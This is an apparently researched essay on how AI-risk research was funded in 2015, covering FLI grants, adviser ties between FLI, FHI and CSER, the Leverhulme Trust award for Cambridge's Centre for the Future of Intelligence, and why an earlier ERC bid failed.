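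Owain Evans received $227,212 to study how a machine could learn what people want by watching what they choose. Existing methods assumed that people always choose the best means to their ends. If a driver took a slow road, a machine using these methods would infer that he preferred it, when he might have failed to find the faster one. Evans planned to write algorithms that allowed for mistakes, procrastination and impulse, and to check the results against people's own accounts of their preferences. He also wanted to know whether a machine could learn all human values this way.

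Cotton-Barratt received $119,670 to build a model of where extra money for AI safety would do the most good. The answer would depend on when human-level AI arrived, how it was designed, and whether a better system soon replaced it. Funders should pay for direct work on safety if human-level AI was coming soon, but put more into theory and building up the field if it was a long way off. His project was therefore relevant to the centre's premise that the work could not wait.

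FLI listed Cotton-Barratt under the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in Oxford, but the Oxford Martin School counted his grant as FHI's. If his grant is included, FHI researchers led projects worth $1,846,882, more than a quarter of the round, though part of the money for the Oxford–Cambridge centre was meant for Cambridge. Funding several FHI-led projects seems to conflict with FLI's rule of inviting at most one full proposal from a closely associated group of applicants. But MIRI won two grants, so FLI probably applied the rule to teams rather than institutions.

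### How Oxford and Cambridge shared the grant

FLI sent each award to the lead applicant's institution, in this case Oxford, which could pass part of the money to Cambridge. Neither university announced how they would divide the money or the posts.

The two institutes' public statements differ in emphasis. Oxford named both as recipients, but Bostrom said the grant would enable Oxford to expand its research. Two weeks later, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) put the Cambridge centre first and described the two as receiving the money together. Press statements are poor evidence about a budget, and records of what the centre did are more useful.

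Kumar lists two workshops, both held in Oxford, along with three papers and eight continuing projects. Cambridge appears only in the last of the eight projects, as the university setting up the Leverhulme centre, which a different funder was paying for. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* mentions a later and clearer example of joint work, an Oxford–Cambridge workshop planned for February 2017 on bad actors and AI, one of the two dangers in the original summary.

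Oxford therefore did the great majority of the work reported in the first year. Cambridge could still have received a fair share of the grant and had little to report by 2016, because CSER was only just hiring its first researchers, while FHI already had researchers who could start at once.

### A three-year grant paid one year at a time

The centre could be sure of only one year's money at a time because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) renewed its grants annually. Open Philanthropy attributes the annual renewals to the structure of the funding available to FLI. Most of the money FLI paid in 2015 was for first instalments. To receive the next instalment, a grantee had to submit narrative and financial reports and show that the work was progressing and still matched the spirit of the proposal. FLI warned applicants that it would not treat these requirements as a formality.

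The arrangement was at most a nuisance for a professor who wanted a summer's salary, but it was a bigger problem for a new centre, whose main expense would be people it had not yet hired. If SAIRC had appointed a researcher for two years from January 2016, the contract would have run until the end of 2017, but FLI's first instalment covered only the period to August 2016. The university could offer a shorter contract, which might put off good candidates, or offer the full two years and risk having to pay for the rest itself. Few other grantees faced the difficulty on this scale. Open Philanthropy was surprised that many of the three-year projects it looked at had about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. It considered the hiring problem a minor lesson that did not change its view of the competition.

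### Ties between the funder and the bidders

FLI had other links to the institutes behind the bid besides Dewey. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*, published when the open letter came out in January 2015, lists Bostrom, Martin Rees, Musk and Hawking among the members of FLI's scientific advisory board. The University of Cambridge (2014) lists Tegmark, Russell and Hawking as members of CSER's own advisory board, and CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) also lists Musk.

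| Person | Role at FLI or in the competition | Tie to FHI or CSER |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Scientific adviser to FLI | Director of FHI and lead applicant |
| Martin Rees | Scientific adviser to FLI | Co-founder of CSER |
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder of FLI | Co-founder of CSER |
| Max Tegmark | President of FLI | Adviser to CSER |
| Elon Musk | Main donor and scientific adviser to FLI | Adviser to CSER |
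| Stephen Hawking | Scientific adviser to FLI | Adviser to CSER |
| Stuart Russell | Scientific adviser to FLI | Adviser to CSER |
| Daniel Dewey | Helped to administer the competition | Research fellow at FHI |
| Nick Beckstead | Took part in Open Philanthropy's decision to add money | Former employee and current research associate of FHI |

Bostrom was thus an adviser to the organisation judging his application, and Musk was an adviser to one of the institutes his money would support. These ties may have been less improper than they look. Price had recruited famous people to make CSER credible, FLI had the same need, and few famous people were willing to be associated with the subject. A seat on such a board may not have involved any work, let alone a vote on grants.

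But outsiders cannot check this, because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) kept its reviewers' names secret. FLI promised a review process like that of the major American funding agencies, which require reviewers to declare their ties to applicants and stand aside where necessary, but it published no such rule in its call for proposals or its answers to applicants' questions. Open Philanthropy learned from its technical advisers that some applicants were worried about who was on the panel, but it does not explain why.

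Apart from FLI's use of outside experts, the main evidence in its favour is Open Philanthropy's assessment. Open Philanthropy's staff had access to all the proposals and the panel's written reports, and attended the meeting where the panel decided the awards. Open Philanthropy concluded that the panel had consistently judged proposals on quality, without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or people already working on AI safety. Its approval carries some weight because it was willing to criticise FLI on other matters.

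Open Philanthropy was not a disinterested source, though. Beckstead was a friend and former colleague of Dewey, and one of Open Philanthropy's paid scientific advisers was among the applicants. FLI's staff read the account before publication. At the panel's meeting, Open Philanthropy had concentrated on the proposals whose funding depended on its money, which may not have included the centre's. When it reviewed the results a year and a half into the grants, it had already hired Dewey, who supplied many of the judgements.

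In that later review, Open Philanthropy was nevertheless unenthusiastic about the round's six policy and strategy projects. It thought that some of them would probably have gone ahead without FLI, and doubted that it would have wanted to fund any of them directly. It had not studied the projects in depth and did not name them, but SAIRC was presumably one of the six. Dewey put his name to the review despite his ties to FHI.

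Outside reviewers could keep the scoring of proposals impartial, but they had no influence over the terms of the competition. FLI published its call less than three weeks after the Puerto Rico conference, which Bostrom, Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh had attended, and the call asked for a kind of centre that suited their institutes well. Nothing shows that FLI wrote it with FHI and CSER in mind, but few other groups could have met the description in 2015, and most of those would also have known the organisers.

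## How did Cambridge win a Leverhulme centre?

The larger award of 2015 came from the Leverhulme Trust, which had no special interest in AI. On 10 December 2014 the trust announced that it would fund new research centres at British universities, on almost any subject, with up to £10 million each over ten years. The competition began six weeks before FLI published its call and ended five months after FLI announced its winners. Cambridge won £10 million (about $15 million), ten times FLI's grant for the joint centre with Oxford. The award averaged £1 million a year, about three times the FLI grant's yearly amount, and would last more than three times as long.

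### A funder that left the subject open

The Trust dates from 1925, when the first Viscount Leverhulme, a soap manufacturer, provided for it in his will. By 2015 it was giving out more than £80 million a year. Its director, Gordon Marshall, was a sociologist who had previously run the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), the public body that funds British social science.

Marshall described the Trust's approach to funding to researchers at the University of Kent in October 2013, and a research manager there wrote up the talk in Fundermental's *Notes from Leverhulme Visit, October 2013* (2013). Researchers chose the subject of 96 per cent of the Trust's awards. The exception was Programme Grants, worth up to £1.75 million, for which the trustees picked the themes. A new centre could receive nearly six times as much as the largest Programme Grant, with no set theme.

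About half of the awards went to the sciences, 30 per cent to the humanities and 20 per cent to the social sciences. The Trust was used to applications from philosophers. Its newsletter introducing the new centres, Leverhulme Trust (2016), also profiles a philosopher at Nottingham with a fellowship to write a book about absences and nothingness.

Marshall listed four kinds of work that the Trust did not fund: clinical medicine, research with immediate commercial uses, policy-driven research and "advocacy" projects. The last two exclusions were awkward for the people behind CSER. Price and Tallinn had set it up partly to persuade others to take a danger seriously, and FLI had just reserved its Center Grants for work on AI policy. FLI also told its reviewers to consider whether a project would reach the general public, while Marshall said that the Trust had no interest in claims of impact.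 The Trust also did not care about signs of prestige such as citation counts, so CSER's famous advisers officially counted for little.

Marshall's other remarks were more encouraging. The Trust would consider exciting, sound work that was too risky or too interdisciplinary for the public research councils, though it did not want to compete with them or rescue applicants they had rejected. It disliked "empire building" and incremental research. These remarks come from a listener's notes on a talk given more than a year before the new scheme, so they are a guide to the Trust's general outlook rather than to the rules of the 2015 competition.

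The Trust described the scheme in its newsletter (Leverhulme Trust, 2015). It wanted to fund research "of the greatest originality" and to encourage bold, "disruptive" thinking that would transform the understanding of a topic important to contemporary societies. It expected each centre to draw on several disciplines, perhaps in a new combination, and to be able to win an international reputation. It accepted that such research might be "somewhat higher risk". Each British university could lead only one bid.

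### Ten ideas for one place

The Trust had a reason to limit the number of bids. Marshall told his audience at Kent that 14 people handled 4,000 applications a year, or almost 290 each, while the ESRC employed 125 people for 800, or six or seven each. Under the one-bid rule, universities did the first round of sorting.

The research manager at Kent described handling the scheme there in Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015). The manager advertised it across the university, gave academics a month and a half to submit a three-page expression of interest, talked to at least three groups that were planning to apply, and answered many emails. One academic asked whether a film-maker counted as a staff cost, and another asked whether the Trust would favour a "hub and spoke" model, with a main centre and outlying partners. The manager also rang the Trust to ask what it meant by "disruptive thinking".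 The staff were surprised that anyone needed to ask, and said they meant something unusual that would change how people think and work.

Ten groups at Kent applied to be the university's single bid. A panel drawn from different faculties had to choose between unrelated proposals, using guidelines that the manager found scant and cryptic. According to the manager, the Trust wanted a centre with no equivalent anywhere in the world, but also a realistic plan. The panel picked one proposal, and the manager wrote rejection letters to the other nine groups. The selection was finished by the middle of March 2015, and Kent began to develop its bid, which was unsuccessful.

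The manager resented doing the Trust's work for it but thought the contest had been useful because it produced ten collaborations, some of which might find money elsewhere. That is a fair defence for Kent, but the rule was harder on universities with many strong research groups, since their second-best idea could not enter even if it was better than another university's best. If Cambridge had anything like Kent's ten candidates, Price's group may have faced stiffer competition within the university than at the Trust.

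Such a panel also has to guess what the funder will like. When the Trust ran the competition again, the University of Kent's *Leverhulme Research Centres* (2017) told applicants that the Trust was particularly keen this time on the social sciences and humanities, and that the university's own panel would take this into account. A university could therefore reject a proposal the Trust had never seen because its panel thought the Trust would not like it.

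Oxford also held an internal contest for the same call, and announced the deadline in a newsletter for its medical researchers (University of Oxford, 2015). To lead a Leverhulme centre, Bostrom would have had to beat every other group at Oxford that wanted the university's one place. But the limit of one place applied only to the university leading a bid. By joining a bid led from Cambridge, he could share in a centre and leave Oxford's place open to his colleagues in other departments.

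### What Cambridge and the Trust have kept private

Cambridge has not published how it chose Price's proposal, which rivals it turned down or who sat on the panel. Its handling of a later round suggests this is normal. C2D3's *Restricted Call*, a notice from the university's data science network, lists the scheme's terms publicly, but only members in Cambridge who log in can see further details.

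In a statement reproduced in the University of Dundee's *£10m award to establish Leverhulme Centre for Forensic Science at Dundee*, the Trust said that the quality of the bids was exceptionally high and that this made the choice difficult. Neither the Trust's statement nor Marshall's newsletter gives the number of bids or describes a shortlist or interviews, so there is no way to calculate a success rate to compare with FLI's one in eight. The number of bids could not have exceeded the number of universities in the country, which is well over a hundred, but many of them may not have entered.

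Marshall told his audience at Kent that the trustees generally made the final decision after taking advice from reviewers and a small group of academics. They presumably did the same for the centres, as the award came from the Trust's board. Cambridge's full proposal, its budget, the referees' reports and the division of the money between the four partner universities are not public. The public record of the bid consists mainly of announcements that the Trust and the winners made afterwards, and the winners, having just won £10 million, had every reason to describe their plans favourably.

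### The proposal and its partners

Ó hÉigeartaigh developed the proposal while he was running CSER. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) also credits the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), a Cambridge institute that brings together scholars from different departments. Price said that a bid combining so many disciplines and four universities could not have succeeded without CRASSH's "vision and expertise". CSER was three years old and had barely begun to hire researchers, so it had good reason to seek help from an established institute. There is no record of exactly what CRASSH contributed beyond support.

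Price was to direct the centre. His deputy was Zoubin Ghahramani, Cambridge's Professor of Information Engineering and a specialist in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley would run the "spokes", as *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) called them. The grant answered the question from Kent about hubs and spokes by showing that the Trust would at least accept them.

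Most of these people already knew one another. Bostrom and Russell were both advisers to CSER, and both had won money from FLI that summer. According to CSER, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Bostrom together led the joint centre that FLI was funding. Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore had a leading part in both of the year's large awards, although a professor of philosophy held the senior title in each.

Of the five academics with named roles, Price and Bostrom were philosophers, while Ghahramani, Shanahan and Russell worked on AI. This balance helped counter a suspicion that CSER had faced from the start, that people who worried about AI did not understand it. Ghahramani in particular built the kind of system that the centre would study. The university also promised social scientists, but none of the five was one, and none was a lawyer. A centre concerned with weapons and the responsible development of technology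 would soon need lawyers, economists and political scientists, and would have to hire them or borrow them from other departments.

The new centre was to be separate from CSER but work closely with it. It would also work with the joint centre that FLI had funded and, its founders hoped, with FLI itself. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) confirmed that the new centre would be physically based in Cambridge. Bostrom said that the money would let his institute, FHI, "significantly further scale up" its own research and strengthen its international collaborations.

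The applicants announced themes and not a list of research projects. Their public statements in December 2015 mention these:

- different kinds of intelligence
- the responsible development of technology
- autonomous weapons and drones
- the philosophical and practical questions that would arise if people built AI with greater than human intelligence later in the century

### From existential risk to the future of intelligence

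The new centre's name mentions neither risk nor artificial intelligence, whereas CSER's included "existential risk". The University of Cambridge (2015) used the phrase "opportunities and challenges" three times in announcing the award, and used the word "risk" only in connection with CSER. It also quoted Stephen Hawking, who thought that the arrival of machines more intelligent than people would probably be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Bostrom could have used the same remark to argue for an institute devoted to the worst case, but Cambridge used it to support a centre that would study both outcomes.

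How the founders and funders described the centre depended a good deal on their readers.

| Source | Likely readers | Description of the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ó hÉigeartaigh, on FLI's website | People already worried about AI | Safe and beneficial AI in the long term "at its core", with a wider remit than catastrophe and superintelligence |
| University of Cambridge | Journalists and the public | The opportunities and challenges of AI, in both the short and the long term |
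| Oxford Martin School | Oxford's supporters | A partnership on the impacts of machine intelligence, which would help FHI to grow |
| Leverhulme Trust | Academics looking for grants | A new interdisciplinary field of research on the long-term impacts of AI |

These descriptions are consistent but differ in emphasis. On FLI's website, Ó hÉigeartaigh presented the centre as the next step in a campaign. He traced it to the research agenda from Puerto Rico, thanked Musk for his support of the field, and told readers who wanted to work on AI safety where to apply. In Cambridge's press release, he said the centre would put CSER's concerns about high-level AI "in a broader context".

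The Trust came closest to publicly explaining its choice in a single line of its newsletter. There, Marshall singled out the long-term impacts of AI, which CSER and FHI had studied all along, and did not mention weapons or any other immediate problem. If that line reflects what the trustees liked, the wider remit may have mattered less to them than the prospect of founding a field.

The applicants gave several reasons for studying more than catastrophic risks. Price said that the consequences of machine intelligence could be good or bad and that people had "barely begun" to consider either. A centre that looked only at the dangers would miss half the subject, including how to make good use of the technology. Ghahramani argued that machines could already come close to human ability at recognising images, translating languages and driving cars, so researchers needed to find out where this was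 leading and make sure that people benefited. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that worries about very advanced AI made more sense alongside related questions about intelligence, technology and weapons.

Price's claim that the work had barely begun was an overstatement that favoured his own bid, since a funder that wanted something new would naturally prefer to hear that the field was empty. FHI had existed for ten years, and Bostrom's book was a bestseller. When Bostrom welcomed the same grant, he called FHI a "world-leading pioneer", and the Oxford Martin School described it as the largest institute in the world working on smarter-than-human AI. Price was right that very few people worked on the subject, and that hardly any of them were social scientists or lawyers.

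A wider subject suited the Trust in at least three ways, though none of the applicants said in public that they had widened it for that reason. The first was that it made the centre more novel. According to the manager at Kent, a centre had to have no equivalent anywhere. A Cambridge centre on the risk of superintelligence would have had two, FHI and Cambridge's own CSER, and a referee could reasonably have asked why the Trust should pay for a third. The applicants made FHI a partner rather than a rival, and chose a subject that neither institute covered as a whole.

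The call's emphasis on "contemporary societies" was another problem for a bid about machines that did not exist and might not for a century. Diplomats and armies were already dealing with autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, and FLI had funded a project on them that summer. Including these weapons gave the centre something to study immediately and gave lawyers and political scientists a reason to join.

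The Trust also disliked advocacy. CSER existed to reduce a danger that its founders had already decided was real. A centre for the study of intelligence could ask what intelligence is, how many forms it takes and what follows when machines have it, without assuming an answer. This was closer to the curiosity-driven research the Trust said it preferred. The change of focus was also substantive. Bostrom argued that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have disastrous aims. Whether he was right depends partly on what intelligence is, which the philosophers and computer scientists in the bid were well placed to investigate.

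The timing suggests that the applicants did not choose the new subject only to appeal to the Leverhulme Trust. Participants at the Puerto Rico conference had already discussed AI's benefits as well as its dangers in January 2015, when the Leverhulme bid was still at an early stage, and CSER's founders had never limited CSER to a single technology. The applicants may have wanted a wider centre for its own sake and noticed that the Trust would like it too. The bid to FLI is better evidence that they fitted each proposal to the funder's call. In the same months, some of the same people asked FLI for a centre that would deal only with AI beyond human abilities and would write policies for it.

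The wider remit had a drawback for anyone mainly concerned with catastrophe. A drone can pick its own targets without being more intelligent than a person, and research on how to regulate it may be of little help in controlling a machine that is. Both problems involve keeping human control over a system that acts on its own, but a researcher can spend a career on the first without working on the second. Because "opportunities and challenges" excludes almost nothing, a centre with that brief could move over ten years towards the problems that are easiest to study and publish on. However, problems that already exist provide evidence, and there was very little evidence behind speculation about superintelligence in 2015.

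### The award and the other winners

The Trust announced four centres on 3 December 2015. It described each award as "up to" £10 million, but the universities mostly left "up to" out of their headlines.

| University | Director | Subject | Main fields involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | Huw Price | The future of intelligence | Philosophy, computer science, social science |
| Dundee | Sue Black | Forensic science | Anatomy, chemistry, genetics, law |
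| Liverpool | Andrew Cooper | Design of functional materials | Chemistry, computer science, robotics, management |
| Sheffield | David Beerling | Climate change mitigation | Plant and earth science, social science, ethics |

Together the four centres could cost the Trust £40 million. Marshall said the awards the board made at its last meeting of the year were worth £70 million in total, so the centres were more than half of that if he counted them at their full cost. This was a serious commitment for a funder that usually supported single projects.

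Black wanted to deal with what she called a crisis in forensic science. Courts relied on fingerprints, DNA and other traces, but the research behind several types of evidence had gaps. She planned to fill them with the help of the police, lawyers and judges who used the results. The new centre would grow out of one she already ran at Dundee, on anatomy and the identification of human remains.

Cooper, a chemist, wanted a new way of designing materials atom by atom. According to the University of Liverpool's *£10M awarded for Leverhulme centre in new materials*, his team would combine advanced methods of making materials with ideas from computer science. Cooper said they were not aiming at any particular material or use. Like the Cambridge applicants, he avoided something the Trust would not fund, in his case research with an immediate commercial application. He also had more partners than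 Price, including Diamond Light Source (the national synchrotron) and universities and institutes in Saudi Arabia and Germany.

Beerling's proposal was the closest to Cambridge's in its reasoning. He would test whether farmers could remove carbon dioxide from the air by spreading crushed silicate rock on their fields (University of Sheffield, 2015). Rain and plants naturally break down such rock in a reaction that takes up carbon dioxide, and the carbon eventually settles on the sea floor. This process has stabilised the climate for millions of years, and plants would speed it up. The researchers would measure the effect with computer models, laboratory experiments and large field trials. Beerling argued that it was risky to rely on emissions cuts without looking for an alternative, and he called climate change a matter of justice between generations. Price and his colleagues also asked for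 money to prepare for a danger that would fall mostly on people in the future, but no one could run a trial on superintelligence equivalent to Beerling's field trials.

An established professor led each of the four winning bids, with colleagues from other fields and partners outside the university. Each bid promised to change how a whole field worked instead of answering one question within it. The applicants had evidently read the call closely. The Trust had asked for a "step-change" in understanding, and Black's colleague Niamh Nic Daeid and Beerling both promised one in their own fields, while Cambridge quoted the phrase from the call.

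The subjects also show that the Trust read its own exclusions narrowly. Forensic science matters to the courts and carbon removal to governments, but the Trust didn't count either as policy-driven research. It seems to have objected to projects that set out to answer a government's question or promote a cause, not to subjects that politicians might care about. A centre on the future of AI could therefore study the control of autonomous weapons, as long as it presented this as research.

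Price, a philosopher, was the only director from the humanities, and his deputy at Cambridge was a machine learning specialist. The other three directors were scientists who brought in social scientists or ethicists to study the consequences of their work. The Trust later moved toward the Cambridge model. According to C2D3, in a later round it expected proposals to integrate the social sciences and humanities, and did not want bids framed mainly in terms of the physical and life sciences.

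The scheme became a regular one, as Marshall had hoped. Smith interviewed him for Research Professional News before the second round, and reported that applicants had to show that a centre would achieve more than a smaller project and would not duplicate work on a similar scale. The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Centenary Research Centres 2027* gives February 2027 as the opening date of the next competition. Each university may still submit only one application, and Glasgow planned to choose its candidate months in advance.

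A centre with a ten-year award from the Trust still depends on its university. Scottish Legal News' *Dundee University to close cutting-edge forensic science research centre* reports that Dundee, facing a £30 million shortfall, later told staff at Black's former centre that it intended to close it. This put 24 jobs at risk, some paid for by the university and others by research money.

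## Why did these bids succeed when an earlier one had failed?

CSER had already applied for a large grant in January 2013, two months after its public launch. It had no research staff and no long-term funding, so Price had asked FHI to join him in approaching academic funders. They applied first to the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's main funder of basic research, for a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk".

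### The European refusal

The bid's joint principal investigators were Price, Bostrom, Martin Rees and Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist who works on sustainability and what people owe to later generations. In August 2013 Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that the bid had passed two rounds and he expected a final decision at the end of the year. If it won, he wrote in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, CSER could be hiring a full research team by the following spring.

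The ERC turned the bid down at a very late stage. Ó hÉigeartaigh had also posted his report on the LessWrong forum, as *Update on establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. When a reader there asked how the bid had gone, he replied that the reviewers had ranked it very highly but that it had always been a long shot, since the applicants wanted "a lot of money for what is not a 'traditional' academic discipline". CSER had the same result with a bid that autumn to the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a British public funder. Ó hÉigeartaigh is the only source for what the reviewers thought, and as a losing applicant he had some reason to emphasize the high ranking.

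The European application was probably for about £5 million. Beckstead (2014), in *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, gives that figure as the cost of the work in a large application CSER had recently made, very likely the European one. The money would have paid for a full-time director, eight or nine postdoctoral researchers, a project manager and an administrator. At the time, CSER's funding was £60,000 from Tallinn, part of it already spent, and another £24,000.

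Neither man named the ERC scheme, but the details fit the Synergy Grants, an experimental programme for groups of two to four lead researchers. Just under 450 groups applied in 2013 and 13 won, according to L24's *ERC Synergy Grants 13 frontier research projects to get 150 million*, a reprint of the ERC's announcement. If CSER's bid was among the unsuccessful ones that year, its rejection hardly needs a special explanation, because 97 per cent of applicants failed. The average award was €11.5 million, and CSER had asked for £5 million, then worth about €6 million. The lack of a recognised discipline would therefore have been a bigger obstacle than the size of its request.

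The way the ERC judged these grants could have made that obstacle worse. Five panels sifted the applications, two each for the physical and life sciences and one for the social sciences and humanities, and a mixed panel of 22 then made the final choice, according to the European Research Council's *ERC Synergy Grant Panel 2013* (2013). The winners included a team that wanted to take the first picture of a black hole and another that wanted to study the effects of a phosphorus shortage. Both projects were ambitious, but astronomers know how to assess a proposal in astronomy, whereas there were no professors of existential risk to put on a panel.

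### Two other grants in 2015

Eighteen months later, the ERC gave Bostrom his own €2 million grant to find a better guide to decisions than the precautionary principle. That principle says people should hold back from a possibly dangerous technology until scientists know more. Bostrom objected in the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) that finding out more can itself be dangerous, as it might be with a geoengineering experiment.

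According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, Bostrom planned to use voting theory to make decisions when people don't know which moral view is right. He would combine this with methods for handling ignorance about the facts, including doubts about the models researchers rely on. He would then derive practical rules by working through three cases: geoengineering, biotechnology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and machine intelligence.

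The money came at a useful time. Beckstead reports that the project paying Bostrom's salary was due to end in August 2015, and that FHI had not found a replacement by April 2014.

CSER's first large grant came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, one of the charities that the investor John Templeton founded. The foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* records an award to Cambridge of $2,744,668, about £1.8 million, for three years from October 2015, with Price as director. This closely matches a smaller plan that Ó hÉigeartaigh had described in April 2014. He wanted £1.5–2 million for a three-year "pilot phase" with a director, four researchers and half an administrator, which would help CSER raise money for something bigger. The foundation later gave CSER a second grant, and it also describes the first project as a pilot in *A Science of Global Risk*.

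| Bid | Funder | Lead applicants | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A New Science of Existential Risk | ERC | Price, Bostrom, Rees, Dasgupta | about £5 million | Refused around the end of 2013 |
| Uncertainty and Precaution | ERC | Bostrom | €2 million | Won, June 2015 |
| Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI strategy | FLI | Bostrom | $1.5 million | Won, July 2015 |
| Managing Extreme Technological Risk | Templeton World Charity Foundation | Price | $2.7 million | Won, began October 2015 |
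| Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Leverhulme Trust | Price | £10 million | Won, December 2015 |

Three of the four successful bids were for much less than £5 million, so the applicants may have done better partly by asking for less. The exception was the Leverhulme award, which was twice the size of the refused bid and, at £1 million a year, had about the same annual cost to the funder as that bid would have had.

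### Funders that wanted risky subjects

FLI and the Leverhulme Trust both advertised for research that more cautious funders might avoid. FLI went further, seeking proposals that would do badly elsewhere. Sandberg recalls that academic funders prefer work with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and a clear disciplinary home, and that FHI began with none of these.

But the ERC also said it wanted to take risks. Agence Europe's *ERC continues pilot initiative on synergies* (2013) describes the Synergy Grants as money for exploratory, interdisciplinary work with an uncertain outcome. The EU's research commissioner welcomed that year's winners by saying, "You have to take risks to get exceptional results." In 2015 the ERC's president said that the panels for the scheme that funded Bostrom had looked for proposals "bold enough to provide radical new knowledge", according to Horizon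 2020 Projects' *ERC awards Advanced Grants to 190 researchers*. Most funders like to think of themselves as bold, so their public statements don't explain why one bid was refused and the others succeeded.

The kind of risk matters more. A team that sets out to photograph a black hole may fail, but nobody doubts that black holes belong to astronomy. CSER wanted the ERC's reviewers to accept a new subject as well as a difficult project. Applicants to FLI did not have to justify the subject, because its competition was about making AI safe and beneficial. The Leverhulme Trust had not chosen AI, but it had asked for new combinations of disciplines, so reviewers could hardly mark a bid down for not fitting a traditional discipline.

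Templeton's reasons are less clear, because the foundation has not explained its choice. It filed the grant under "Other Charitable Purposes", and its project summary gives the lack of serious scientific attention to extreme risks as a reason to study them. That is consistent with a preference for neglected subjects, but the summary probably repeats the applicants' own argument.

Bostrom won his ERC grant with a proposal that fit within ethics and decision theory, so a taste for unclaimed subjects does not explain his success. The European Research Council's *ERC Advanced Grants 2014 results* (2015) lists him under social sciences and humanities. Only 34 of the 525 proposals in that group won funding, a success rate of 6.5 per cent, according to Research Professional News' *8 per cent success rate for ERC advanced grants* (2015).

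The two European decisions are the closest here to a controlled comparison. The funder was the same, Bostrom was an applicant both times, and both proposals concerned catastrophic risks from technology. The second time, he proposed to improve on a well-known principle using established methods, instead of founding a new science. The sum, the date and probably the scheme also differed, and given the odds, luck could explain either result. Still, the comparison supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the lack of an established discipline had counted against CSER.

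By April 2014 FHI had won a smaller Leverhulme grant for population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people in them. The grant would pay for Toby Ord, part of the philosopher Hilary Greaves's time and one new researcher. The Leverhulme Trust had therefore backed FHI's philosophers on an established philosophical question before it considered the proposal for a centre on AI.

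### Eminent applicants and AI scientists

The refused bid also had Price's chair and the names of Oxford and Cambridge behind it, so these can't explain why the others succeeded. It had the most distinguished team of the five bids, including Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, and Dasgupta, one of the best-known economists in Britain.

Eminence may still have been necessary. It probably helped a centre with no research staff reach the last stage of the European competition, and it would have helped Price's group become Cambridge's single candidate for a Leverhulme centre. The only inside account of its effect is a sentence by Ó hÉigeartaigh in the *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016). He said CSER's first successful grants leaned heavily towards philosophy and social science, partly because of its "initial reputational resources, leadership, and opportunities".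 This plausibly explains which disciplines got the money, but he was not explaining why some bids won and others lost.

The applicants' record had also improved between the bids. In January 2013 CSER had done little beyond announcing itself. Bostrom submitted his successful ERC proposal in 2014, the year *Superintelligence* appeared, and by the time of the Leverhulme competition CSER had run lectures and workshops for two years. Reviewers who would not fund a plan in 2013 had more evidence to judge in 2015, though none has said publicly that this made the difference.

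CSER had also listed AI scientists as advisers before the ERC rejected its bid. A 2013 post on the FluTrackers forum, *Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, copies a list of advisers that includes Murray Shanahan of Imperial College and Sean Holden of Cambridge's Computer Laboratory. A forum copy is weak evidence, but several other names on the list also appear in Ó hÉigeartaigh's report from that August.

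By 2015 AI scientists had become partners in a bid, with their own research to do. None of the four lead applicants to the ERC was an AI scientist, but three AI scientists had named roles in the Leverhulme centre. Including them addressed an objection that Ó hÉigeartaigh knew about. In undated comments on LessWrong, posted as sean o h, he warned someone preparing a talk on AI risk to expect a sceptic to ask why philosophers and mathematicians deserved more attention than the people building the technology.

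Having AI scientists as partners explains the Leverhulme award well, but it doesn't explain the other grants as well. At FLI, the AI scientists mattered at an earlier stage, because Musk cited their concern when he announced his gift. The bid for the joint centre was about policy. Templeton's grant covered biotechnology as well as AI and had a philosopher as director. Bostrom was the only named winner of his ERC grant.

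### Catastrophe or opportunity

In its profile of Price on his retirement, the University of Cambridge later described the Leverhulme centre as looking at AI from "perhaps a more positive angle" than CSER. A wider framing suited the Trust and is a reasonable explanation of that award. It explains the other awards poorly, since Bostrom and his partners won FLI funding with a narrower subject, AI that surpassed human abilities.

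In 2015 Templeton funded a bid with a smaller budget but much the same message about catastrophe that the ERC had rejected in 2013. The applicants replaced "existential risk" with "extreme technological risk" in the title, but the summary still ends with the hope of reducing the risk of "our species being wiped out by its own technological success".

Bostrom also kept the word "catastrophic" in his European proposal, while presenting the problem as one about decisions under uncertainty. Oxford's announcement gives the project's title as "Ethical Decisions Involving Catastrophic Threats", but CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4* has "Environmental" instead of "Ethical". This may just be a slip, but an environmental title would have placed the project in an older debate, since the precautionary principle is best known from environmental policy.

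Ó hÉigeartaigh, who developed the Leverhulme proposal, tended to fit his message to his audience. In the same LessWrong comments, he said that British policymakers and people in industry were more receptive when he talked about "responsible innovation" and made clear that he was in favour of progress. He also warned that talk of "astronomical stakes" could strike some audiences, perhaps especially in Europe, as grandiose. These remarks are about speeches and meetings, so they don't show whether he tailored the proposal in the same way.

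He did the same when he announced the new centre to supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and had long backed research on existential risk. In *New Leverhulme Centre on the Future of AI* (2015), he told them its remit was only "slightly broader" than CSER's work on catastrophic AI risk. If that was his real view, the framing had changed less than it appeared from the public announcement.

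### Donors who already agreed

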